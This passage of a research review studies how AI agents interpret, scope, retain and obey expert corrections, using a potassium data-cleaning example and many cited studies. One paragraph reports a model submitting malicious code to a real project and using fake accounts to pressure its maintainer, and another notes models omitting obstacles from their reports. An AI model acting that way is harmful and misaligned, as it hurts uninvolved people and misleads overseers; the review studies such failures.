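Versions 2 and 3 are the fairest comparison because they give nearly the same instructions in a different layout. Version 2 describes one loop for both difficulty levels, and version 3 writes out the loop separately for each. The average score rose from 0.63 to 0.90 for ChatGPT-5 and from 0.32 to 0.52 for Phi4, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had already reached 1.00 with version 2. Both versions are in ordinary English, so the gain doesn't depend on special notation. It probably comes from the model no longer having to track which level it is on. The specialist could do the same by writing one sentence about dialysis patients and another about everyone else. The evidence is thin, since Jin tested a single conversation script and scored the runs by hand.

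ChatGPT-5's trouble with "more" also shows the risk of asking a language model to enforce a strict syntax. Ordinary software can ignore capitalization every time with one line of code. If a correction form has fixed commands such as "KEEP" and "FLAG", a program should read them, and the model should handle only the parts that need interpretation.

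## Whether a correction is applied in the right cases, kept and obeyed

An agent can understand a correction correctly and still get the work wrong. It may apply the correction to cases the expert didn't have in mind, lose track of it during a long job, or repeat it accurately and then break it. The expert is also sometimes mistaken, and then obeying the correction makes the work worse.

### Corrections that spread too far

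Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that overgeneralises will also drop emojis from emails to friends. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured this problem and proposed a training method to reduce it. They gave a small open model, Mistral 7B, 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some situations. S_in is how much better the model followed the feedback on requests it covered, with a maximum of 1. S_out is how much the model's behaviour changed on requests it did not cover, so it should be close to 0. The overall score is

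S_overall = (S_in + (1 − S_out)) / 2.

Their method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into a set of training examples. GPT-4 writes some requests that the feedback covers and others that only look similar. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, it covers "Write a basic Queue class in Python" but not "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" The small model answers each request, then revises its answers to the covered ones so that they follow the feedback. Training minimises

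L = L_prefer(covered) + λ₁ L_copy(unrelated) + λ₂ L_copy(similar).

The first term trains the model to prefer its revised answers. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train it to keep giving its original answers to unrelated requests and to those that only look similar.

| Method | S_in | S_out | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Same, but the model first reasons about whether the feedback applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
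| Training on covered requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The prompt in the top row already told the model to apply the feedback only where relevant, and some feedback, such as the emoji example, includes its own scope. So stating the scope in words was not enough for this model. Making it reason about relevance halved the spread of feedback to cases where it didn't apply, but the model then often ignored the feedback where it did apply. Current models are much better at judging relevance, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest.

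Some newer systems store a correction as text and record when it applies. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns a correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions. The system does not store instructions that concern only the current task. If it cannot determine what a correction means or where it applies, it keeps the rule inactive.

Deciding what to store is difficult because people mix lasting preferences with one-off details. Someone commenting on a draft may ask for shorter sentences and point out a wrong name in the same message. *Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGrain, a method that splits such feedback into single rules and stores only those it marks as lasting.

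Wang and colleagues tested it with three small models on five writing tasks, using feedback written entirely by a language model. Prompting untrained models to sort feedback in this format did not reliably help. Their average scores were 70.4, 73.1 and 77.0 when they stored nothing, and 69.4, 70.9 and 77.2 when they sorted the feedback. With training, SkillGrain scored 82.0, 84.0 and 87.3. But models trained only to write better responces came within two points of those scores, so most of the gain probably came from practice at the writing tasks. The structure did help, but only slightly.

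### What an "applies to" field would change

The kidney specialist's message about potassium did not specify which patients it covered or whether it would still hold next month. A form could ask for both:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Keep potassium readings above 7.0 mmol/L |
| Applies to | Patients on dialysis |
| Does not apply to | Samples that look haemolysed |
| Lasts | This batch and all later ones |

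An agent that follows this form will not lift the limit for newborns, and it will not resume deleting dialysis readings when the next batch arrives. A program can also use the "applies to" entry to select the rows, so the model does not have to judge relevance each time.

The specialist may not know the right boundary yet. Suppose next month's data contain 100 readings above 7.0. Sixty are true readings from dialysis patients, 15 are true readings from patients with failing kidneys who are not on dialysis, and 25 are false readings from other patients. The agent still deletes high readings that the correction does not cover. The table shows the results of three possible entries, assuming the specialist judges correctly when asked.

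| "Applies to" | True readings lost | False readings kept | Readings to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on dialysis | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| All patients | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Patients on dialysis; ask about the others | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The third entry requires the specialist to make 40 decisions, but these also help to find the boundary. After a few, the specialist may notice that the true readings come from patients with failing kidneys and extend the rule. A compulsory field without this option would force the specialist to guess, and the agent could not tell the guess from settled medical knowledge.

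Many people would struggle to fill in such a field. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, found that the feedback often lacked the detail needed to act on it. One participant said that explaining why a response is wrong "is hard". Working out where the explanation stops applying is likely to be harder.

### Corrections that fade

By default, a correction affects only the conversation in which someone gives it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies language feedback partly by how long its effect lasts. A comment such as "Step 3 has an error" can redirect one piece of work but leaves the model unchanged, while feedback used in training affects all later work. A comment stored in the agent's memory falls between the two.

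Models can lose track of instructions even within one conversation. In Multi-IF, a 2024 benchmark cited by Jin, accuracy fell from 87.7% on the first turn to 70.7% on the third. Forgetting may explain only part of the drop, because each turn added instructions to the earlier ones and the models had to satisfy them all. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower on average when users revealed a request piece by piece than when they gave it all at once. Models tended to settle on an answer too early and then failed to recover when more information arrived, which is relevant to corrections because they also arrive after the model has committed to an answer.

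DeepSeek-V3.2 had perfect runs of Jin's 21-turn maths tutor, so a decline over turns is not inevitable. But the tutor's instructions stayed the same, whereas an expert who corrects an agent keeps adding new ones.

### Standing instruction files

A standing instruction is a correction saved to apply to later tasks as well as the current one. Programmers usually put standing instructions in a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of each session. These files are the best-studied example of corrections meant to last.

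Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 instructions from such files against code that agents had contributed to real projects. A language model wrote a small program for each instruction to test whether a contribution complied. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every contribution where they applied, 37.3% in none, and only the remaining 8.3% in some.

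That split is partly due to thin evidence. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant contribution, so their rate had to be 0% or 100%. Also, only 71.3% of the 94 test programs the researchers examined tested the right thing. Some of the faulty ones treated an example in the instruction as a literal requirement, which made agents look less obedient than they were. Others gave a pass when they found no evidence, which had the opposite effect.

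Voria and colleagues could check only instructions that leave a trace in the finished files. An instruction to run a linter, a program that looks for faults in code, is clear, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. Similarly, if the specialist told the agent to check the haemolysis index before deleting a reading, the cleaned table would not show whether it had done so. A form could make this instruction checkable by requiring the agent to record the index beside each deletion.

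McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested how reliably a coding agent follows an instruction in 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", an instruction so simple that misunderstanding could hardly explain a failure. McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction, split the material across several files and added a second file that contradicted the instruction. None of these changes had a detectable effect, although programmers often blame the file's length or the instruction's position when an agent overlooks an instruction. The evidence for no effect was fairly good for length and contradiction, but weaker for position and splitting.

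The amount of work the agent had already done in the session mattered more. With each further function, the odds of compliance (the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying) fell by about 5.6% on average. If the decline were steady, ten more functions would multiply the odds by

0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.56,

so an agent that started at 90% compliance would end at about 83%. In fact the decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions, and it did not appear in every task. McMillan also noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test. If it holds for other work, an agent that cleans twelve tables in one session could keep the dialysis readings in the first and delete them in the fifth, with the specialist's correction in its instructions the whole time.

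### The cost of a condition

The wording of a standing instruction can matter even when its scope stays the same. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested four wordings of a similar instruction about a comment, which they added to the files for 86 programming tasks. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment. The table shows the percentage of compliant sessions, with the wordings shortened.

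| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the comment to every function you add or modify | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 |
| Same, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 |
| If you add or modify a function, add the comment | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 |
| Never add or modify a function without the comment | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording. For the three models in the table, the conditional version did worse than the direct instruction, although both covered the same functions. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a condition makes the agent first judge whether its action qualifies, which gives it another chance to overlook the instruction. Adding a reason worsened Claude Sonnet 5's results, improved gpt-oss-120b's and made no clear difference to Claude Opus 5's.

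This is awkward for templates such as EARS, because most EARS sentence types start with a condition. "When a dialysis patient's potassium reading exceeds 7.0 mmol/L, the agent shall keep the reading" resembles the wording that did worse. "Keep every potassium reading above 7.0 mmol/L from a dialysis patient" has the same scope and resembles the wording that did better. The researchers tried only one sentence of each type and one kind of instruction, so the difference could come from those sentences. But the direct version is easy to try, and a form with an "applies to" field could generate it automatically.

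### When the correction is wrong

An agent that keeps and obeys every correction will also keep and obey mistaken ones. Tayal and colleagues warn that storing poor feedback spreads its errors to later work. The specialist could misremember a patient's treatment, look at the wrong row or mistake a good sample for a haemolysed one.

One remedy is to treat a correction as a claim that might be false. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A simulated person tells the agent where to find an object, and the agent can accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the person about it. Let π be the probability that the claim is true, C_FA the cost of accepting a false claim and C_TR the cost of rejecting a true one. Then

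expected cost of accepting = (1 − π) × C_FA,

expected cost of rejecting = π × C_TR.

If looking is certain to settle the matter, its only downside is the effort. The agent looks when that downside is smaller than those of accepting, rejecting or asking.

In one case, the person claims that a saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The agent has no evidence either way, so π is 0.5. Both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 1, so accepting and rejecting each have an expected penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the agent goes to the cabinet. It is closed, so the agent opens it, finds a bottle and a plate but no saltshaker, and rejects the claim.

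The researchers tested 972 claims, half of them true. An agent that always accepted claims and one that always rejected them were each wrong 50% of the time. The agent that looked was always right, though the simulation made this easier by providing a complete list of what each place contained.

A second version of the agent also used objects' usual locations to estimate π, so it could skip some checks. It made 4 mistakes in 308 trials, compared with 32 for an agent that relied on the same estimates without looking or asking. The experiment did not establish whether being able to look is better than only being able to ask the person. Every agent eventually completed every task, so a false claim delayed an agent but never caused it to fail.

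The same reasoning can be applied to potassium. Suppose the specialist says that a particular sample is haemolysed, and the agent considers this 80% likely. Accepting the claim means deleting the reading. If the claim is false, that removes a true reading from a patient in danger, so give this mistake a cost of 10. Rejecting a true claim leaves a false reading in the table, at a cost of 2. The expected costs are

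accept: 0.2 × 10 = 2.0,

reject: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

Looking up the haemolysis index takes much less effort than either. If the analyser did not report one, the agent should keep the reading for now and ask, even though the specialist is probably right.

A constrained form helps here if it separates the expert's claims from the command. Cheng and colleagues gave their agent each claim in a fixed format, so it never had to extract one from ordinary prose. The "Reason" box in the potassium form similarly holds a separate claim, "dialysis patients can have true readings this high", which an agent can check against medical references and patients' records. The template sentence leaves out the reason, so it gives the agent much less to check. No form can turn a decision into a checkable fact, though. The researchers still have to decide whether the study should include dialysis patients at all.

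### Wrong edits to shared code

People who work with coding agents often change the code themselves instead of describing what is wrong. Such an edit is a precise correction because it has only one meaning, but it can still be wrong. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 programming tasks in which a simulated user made a plausible but incorrect edit while the agent was working. The edits averaged seven lines, and the agent received a message about each one. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the two models whose scores fell least and the two whose scores fell most.

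| Model | Without the edit | With the edit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

The average loss was 7.7 points. Ability at the original tasks did not fully predict how well a model handled the edits. MiniMax M2.7 solved more tasks than GLM 5.1 without the edits (76.5% against 72.7%), but fewer with them (62.7% against 68.3%).

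In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's wrong code remained at the end. Keeping it can't explain all of those failures, because the models also failed about a quarter of the tasks when nobody interfered. Some agents replaced the wrong code but then failed to test the result properly. The two strongest models had only small losses, which shows that an agent can handle a wrong correction if it tests the outcome against the original task.

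An agent that rejects a correction must also tell the person clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) covers seven models and five languages. When requests for study materials or academic papers contained a false statement, the models objected in 65.3% of responses, but they typically said directly that it was wrong in fewer than half of these. Some responses praised or confirmed the statement first and disagreed later. In another experiment, with 300 people, such mixed responses sometimes failed to correct the misconception. A specialist who reads "Good point about the haemolysed samples" may overlook the sentence, two sentences later, saying that the agent kept them. A fixed opening such as "Correction not applied" would be harder to miss.

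### Understanding without compliance

Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce because agents often broke rules that were in their context. They collected cases from 32 long transcripts of one programmer's work with coding agents. In each case, an agent had done something the programmer had corrected. They turned 19 of these cases into new tasks with 29 checks and ran six models on them.

| What the agent received | Checks passed |
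|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved from a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope, plus checks on the agent's behaviour | 70.1% |

Some agents acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plan, then failed to follow it. Others recognised the rule but treated it as less important than finishing the task. Choosing the relevant rules for the agent made no real difference, so having too many rules to read was probably not the main problem.

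The last row combines a more structured rule with software that checks the result. A later experiment helps separate their effects. Three simulated users corrected agents during learning tasks, and the agents then worked on new tasks without further correction. The table shows the percentage of responses that broke at least one applicable preference.

| Benchmark | Model | All rules, as text | Relevant rules, as text | Relevant rules with checks |
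|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

On ClawArena, choosing the relevant rules reduced violations by at most 5 points, while checking the agent's work and sending it back for revision reduced them by about 15 more points. On travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena, the text alone worked fairly well and the checks added little. The main benefit of a structured rule may therefore be that software can test whether the agent followed it.

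Simple rules are the easiest to test. TellOnce uses an ordinary program to check only rules without conditions or exceptions, and checks the rest with a language model, which can make mistakes. The potassium rule has both a condition and an exception, but a hospital could still write a program to check it if the data showed who was on dialysis and which samples were haemolysed. The program would search the cleaned table for each reading that the rule protects and report any that were missing.

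An explicit instruction can also be enough. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

Telling a model a relevant fact was less effective in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked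 less.

The two cases differ in two ways, which makes it hard to identify the cause. OpenAI's models received an instruction, while Claude Mythos 5 received a fact and had to infer that it should stop. An agent can also report a missing file and still do its job, but calling off an attack means giving up the assigned goal. Other evidence suggests that this second difference matters. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a test of whether agents follow the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. Where the rules required an agent to turn down the work, the compliance rate was 0% for all four models, even with the exact rule in the prompt.

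The specialist's correction could have both problems. "Dialysis patients can really run that high" is a fact, and the agent has to infer what to do. An agent told to remove outliers may also see keeping extreme values as failing to finish the job. The specialist could reduce both risks by giving a direct command and changing the goal to match it: "Keep these readings. The table is not finished until they are back in it."

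## Experts write freely and the system restates in a fixed form

An expert doesn't have to choose between prose and a form. The expert can write the correction freely, and the system can then produce a *restatement*, its own version of the correction in a fixed form, and wait for approval before acting. The method has six steps:

1. The expert writes the objection in their own words.
2. The system looks for competing readings of the message.
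3. It asks only about the differences that would change the result.
4. It restates the correction in a fixed form, with examples of cases that the rule will and will not change.
5. The expert approves the restatement or changes it.
6. The system keeps the original message with the approved version.

### The potassium readings, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent deleted 48 potassium readings above 7.0 mmol/L, and the laboratory reported a haemolysis index for every sample. The kidney specialist sends the usual message: "Don't throw out the high potassiums, dialysis patients can really run that high, though some of these look haemolysed." The system applies the four plausible interpretations of this message to the deleted readings and finds that the interpretations would restore 48, 39, 36 and 30 readings, respectively.

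| Patient and sample | Rows | What decides whether to restore them |
|---|---|---|
| On dialysis, sound sample | 30 | Nothing, since all four readings restore them |
| On dialysis, haemolysed | 6 | Whether haemolysed samples are an exception |
| Not on dialysis, sound sample | 9 | Whether the correction covers other patients |
| Not on dialysis, haemolysed | 3 | Both |

The system therefore asks two yes-or-no questions, one about patients who are not on dialysis (12 rows) and one about haemolysed samples (9 rows). It doesn't ask whether "high" begins at 6.5 or 7.0, because the agent deleted nothing below 7.0. It also doesn't ask who is on dialysis, because that is in the hospital's records.

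The specialist replies that patients with kidney failure count too, and that the haemolysed samples need a closer look before anyone decides. Neither reply is a plain yes or no, so the system has to accept free text at this step as well. It then restates the correction:

| Part | Restatement |
|---|---|
| Action | Keep every potassium reading above 7.0 mmol/L |
| Applies to | Patients on dialysis or with kidney failure |
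| Exception | Hold readings from haemolysed samples for the specialist |
| Other patients | Hold for the specialist |
| Lasts | This batch and later ones (assumed) |
| Reason | These patients can have true readings this high |

The word "assumed" marks a part that the specialist never mentioned. The action is a direct command, because that wording worked better than a conditional one when Tsuchida and colleagues tested instructions for coding agents. The system adds some examples:

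| Reading | Patient and sample | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | On dialysis, sound sample | Restored |
| 7.3 | Kidney failure but not on dialysis, sound sample | Restored |
| 7.6 | On dialysis, haemolysed | Held for the specialist |
| 7.8 | No known kidney disease, sound sample | Held for the specialist |
| 5.1 | On dialysis, sound sample | No change |
| 74.0 | On dialysis, sound sample | Restored |

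The last row, a potassium level of 74, is a typing error for 7.4. The agent's original limit had removed it, and the new rule would restore it. The specialist could easily miss this when reading "above 7.0", but a value of 74 is hard to overlook. The specialist tells the system to hold anything above 9.0 and approves the rest. The agent restores 34 readings and holds 14.

### Finding the other readings

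The second step is the hardest, because someone who has misread a sentence without noticing has no reason to look for another meaning. In *Interview Review*, Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues tested whether reviewing a recording of the conversation helps. Of 42 students at universities in the United States and Australia, half played customers with an idea for a phone app, and the other half interviewed them for about 30 minutes. The interviewer and a student who had played a customer in a different interview then each reviewed the recording, noting every remark that seemed unclear and the question they would ask about it.

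| Who noticed the ambiguity | Share of all ambiguities found |
|---|---|
| Interviewer, during the interview only | 30% |
| Interviewer during the interview, and the reviewer | 2% |
| Interviewer, on listening again | 26% |
| Reviewer only | 37% |
| Both, on listening to the recording | 5% |

The interviewers noticed 32% of the ambiguities while they could still ask the customer about them, and reviewers found the other 68% only afterward. The two reviewers found mostly different ambiguities, so the second added many that the first had missed.

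The figures probably exaggerate what the interviewers missed. Reviewers had instructions to stop the recording whenever they would have asked for more detail, which encourages long lists, and nobody tested whether the extra questions would have changed the app. Training may also matter, since the interviewers alone noticed 35% of the ambiguities at the American university, where the course emphasized ambiguity more, but only 8% at the Australian one. Reviews took about twice as long as the interviews, although many students did not record their time.

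An AI system can reread a 19-word correction in seconds, so time is not a serious obstacle. A designer could have a second model interpret the same message without seeing the first model's interpretation. But two models' interpretations may overlap more than two students' do, because the models learn from much of the same text.

### When people ask and when they guess

Software developers often don't ask for clarification when they receive unclear requests. *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 feature requests, which any user can post, for the messaging app Signal and the social network Mastodon. Two annotators found that 12 of the requests were ambiguous, 12 were incomplete and 10 were both. One user who wanted to delete old contact keys wrote "Let us long press them", where "them" could mean the keys or the user's friends.

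Developers did not ask for clarification on 39 of the 50 requests. Only 16 requests were free of defects, so they asked nothing about at least 23 of the 34 defective ones. They often had a good reason not to ask. They closed seven requests as duplicates, four because the feature already existed, and three over privacy or legal concerns, and better wording would not have changed those decisions. When developers did ask, they mostly wanted to know what the user was trying to achieve and seldom asked about the wording.

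Seven of the requests followed a structured template and needed little clarification. K C and colleagues recommend making templates compulsory. But seven is a small number, and users who fill in a template may be more careful to begin with. Compulsory templates could also discourage people who have a real complaint but no clear proposal.

The same researchers interviewed seven developers who had contributed to Signal for *Demystifying Feature Requests* (2025). All seven said they first ask questions when a request is unclear, usually starting with why the user wants the feature. This doesn't match what happened on the 50 requests. The seven were volunteers from about 510 people invited, so they may care about the problem more than most. Two said they used to start work without asking.

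The developers' preference for "why" suggests that asking it would be useful in the third step. If the specialist had sent only the command, the system could have asked why the readings should stay. The specialist would probably have mentioned dialysis, which would have settled several doubts at once.

### How well models choose their questions

Models differ widely in how often they ask users questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 office tasks with missing information and could ask the user for help. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone did not solve the problem, because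 the models then asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

Writing a question is easier for a system than deciding whether one is needed. In *Demystifying Feature Requests*, GPT-4o received the faulty part of a request with an explanation of the fault, and 164 of its 167 sets of questions were correct. When it had to decide for itself whether a request was incomplete, without examples, it marked all 70 test requests as incomplete, while the annotators had marked only 40. On review, the researchers found many of the extra objections reasonable, but a system that always finds something missing can't show an expert which gaps matter.

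A better approach is to test whether the answer to a question would change the result. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for requests to write code. The method first collects many possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each group give the same result and that result differs between the groups. After each reply from the user, a model checks which of the remaining questions still need asking.

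This is close to Yang and colleagues' test for ambiguity. The groups of three reduce the chance that one faulty program makes a pointless question look important.

Fang and colleagues compared four methods on 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per request. Precision is the share of a method's questions that matched a new item on the benchmark's list of necessary questions. Recall is the share of the listed questions that the method asked. The figures are averages over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

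| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| A second agent reviews that decision | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| Questions based on disagreement between programs | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

The third method writes several programs from the same request and asks about the points where they differ. Some programs differ only because they contain mistakes, so the method can raise many false alarms, and its precision is low.

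CONTRA did best on both measures but still missed 62% of the necessary questions. If the two potassium questions each had an independent 38% chance of coming up, the specialist would be asked both only about 14% of the time:

0.38² ≈ 0.14.

The potassium questions may be easier to find because the agent can see the affected rows. The benchmark also counts any question missing from its list as unnecessary, even a sensible one.

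The questions the system asks also depend on the inputs it tries. In a month with only sound samples from dialysis patients, it would drop both potassium questions, so it should also try invented rows like those that could arrive later. Fang and colleagues have a model generate the shared inputs for each question, and note that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none.

### Asking early without asking too much

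Questions work better before the agent starts than during the work. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), two models built software for simulated clients on 100 tasks each. In one arrangement they asked all their questions before writing code, and in the other they could keep asking as they worked. For one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when it asked everything first, and 7 only when it could keep asking. For the other, the numbers were 29 and 3. Being able to keep asking also did not make the models' understanding of the requirements more accurate. This supports settling the meaning of a correction before the agent changes any rows.

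Too many questions can make an expert stop answering carefully. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the burden with a formula that takes account of the quality of the questions as well as their number. The cost of a session is

A = Σ (1 + e + w),

where the sum runs over the questions. The value e is the effort of reading a question and w is how avoidable the question was, both from 0 to 1. A clear, necessary question costs 1, while an obscure and pointless one costs 3. A language model scored both values. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and had a preference, they agreed with the formula 75% of the time about which was more tiring.

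In tests with eight models on customer-service tasks, limiting agents to one to three questions cut this cost by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the score they had earned without a limit. A further version checked each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said and blocked those the agent could answer itself. This lowered the cost by another 13% with little loss in score. Such a check should stop the system from asking the kidney specialist which patients are on dialysis.

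However, limiting questions lowered the average score from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100. That drop may be acceptable when an agent is helping someone shop, but a hospital would not want to lose the one question that protects a true potassium reading. A sensible compromise is to limit the number of questions and hold any rows that remain in doubt. The simulated users in these tests revealed their preferences only when asked, whereas an expert who has just written an objection has usually volunteered a lot of information already.

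### Translation into logic

The most exact restatement is a logical formula, and language models can write one from ordinary prose. *nl2spec* (2023) presented an interactive tool for translating free text into temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually". Even an exact formula can express the wrong requirement.

Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, limit that risk for a simulated vehicle that moves between coloured regions. A requirement might say that whenever the vehicle enters the blue region, it must stay in the green one until it reaches the yellow one. DeepSeek V4 Pro translates each requirement ten times. Software groups the formulas that have the same meaning and ranks the groups by size. The system then combines the top *k* groups into one rule,

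Φ = ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ ∧ … ∧ ψₖ,

and tries to build a controller, the program that steers the vehicle, that satisfies all of them. If the intended meaning is among them, the vehicle will respect it without anyone having to know which formula is right. If the system can't build such a controller, it *abstains*, which means that it issues nothing.

A larger *k* is safer but makes it harder to find a route that satisfies everything. To choose *k*, Bayat and Jungers used 300 specifications whose intended meaning was known. For a risk limit α, they took the smallest *k* such that

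(errors + 1) / (300 + 1) ≤ α,

where an error is a case in which the system issued a controller but the combined rule did not guarantee the intended requirement. With a limit of 15%, the system could make about 44 errors in the 300 cases. They then tested the choice on 826 other specifications.

| Method | Errors, as a share of all requirements | Controllers issued |
|---|---|---|
| One translation, no limit | 22.7% | 88.5% |
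| Limit of 25% | 22.9% | 89.5% |
| Limit of 20% | 16.4% | 86.3% |
| Limit of 15% | 13.5% | 84.6% |
| Limit of 10% | 0% | 0% |

At the 15% limit, the system combined three groups and made far fewer errors while issuing almost as many controllers. The limit applies to errors as a share of all requirements, including those on which the system abstains. Among the controllers it issued, about 16% were wrong (13.5 / 84.6), compared with about 26% for a single translation. At the 10% limit, the only safe choice was to abstain every time.

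This is probably because the model often made the same mistake in all ten translations. Even when the system combined every group, for about 17% of the requirements the combined rule was satisfiable but didn't guarantee the intended meaning. More translations can't fix an error they all share, but a person who knows what the requirement meant can fix it if they see the system's version in a form they understand.

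The guarantee also depends on new requirements resembling the 300 used for calibration. A specialist who corrects an agent twice a month would take more than 12 years to supply 300, so a hospital would have to pool corrections from many people and record what each correction meant.

Combining interpretations works better for some corrections than for others. If one interpretation forbids deleting dialysis readings and another forbids deleting any high reading, an agent can satisfy both by deleting no readings. It can't satisfy both an interpretation that restores the haemolysed samples and one that leaves them out. In that case, it can restore the 30 rows on which all four interpretations agree and hold the other 18 until the specialist answers.

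### Approval without reading

The method fails if the expert approves a restatement without checking it. A fluent restatement is easy to accept, and once approved it looks like the expert's own decision. The closest evidence comes from electronic prescriptions, where prescribers accept values the software has filled in.

Turchin, Sawarkar and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of EHR User Interface Changes on Internal Prescription Discrepancies*, studied a system used by clinics in Massachusetts. It had drop-down menus for details such as dose and frequency, and a box for special instructions. The two sometimes conflicted, so a prescription might have one capsule three times a day in the menus but two tablets three times a day in the box. This was often because prescribers left the default values in the menus and typed the real instructions in the box.

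Examples are a better defence than a warning to read carefully, because they show what a rule would do. A reader can skim a rule about values "above 7.0" but is more likely to notice a restored value of 74. Fang and colleagues describe an earlier tool, TiCoder, that asks users to judge generated tests and uses the answers to work out what they want. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies a related idea to rules about sequences of events, using queries that tell candidate rules apart. For the potassium correction, the most informative examples are the rows on which the four readings disagree, since a row restored under all four doesn't help the specialist choose between them.

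The system could also leave one of those rows blank and ask the specialist to fill in the result. If the specialist's answer differs from the restated rule's result, either the answer or the rule is wrong. This takes a few seconds, and the specialist can't do it by reflexively clicking "Approve".

### When the fields and the message disagree

If the original message is kept beside the restatement, the two can conflict, as they often do in prescriptions. Turchin and colleagues ran a program over 954,446 prescriptions that had special instructions and found a contradiction in 18.4% of them. The program made mistakes, but pharmacy students who checked 1,000 prescriptions by hand found a similar rate of 20%. Besides the unread defaults, the main cause was that someone later changed the menus or the box and forgot to update the other.

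Singh, Mani and colleagues (2009), in *Prescription errors and outcomes related to inconsistent information*, found a much lower rate. Pharmacists at one hospital reported contradictions in 532 of 55,992 new prescriptions, or 0.95%. This rate is a share of all new prescriptions, while Turchin and colleagues looked only at those with free text that could conflict with the menus. About 20% of the errors could have caused moderate to severe harm.

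A safety brief from NABP, an association of pharmacy regulators, describes a prescription for the seizure drug gabapentin. The directions field listed one tablet three times a day, but the note listed one tablet twice a day for a week, then three times a day. A pharmacist who missed the note would have started the patient on too high a dose. The brief advises staff who see two sets of directions to ask which is right.

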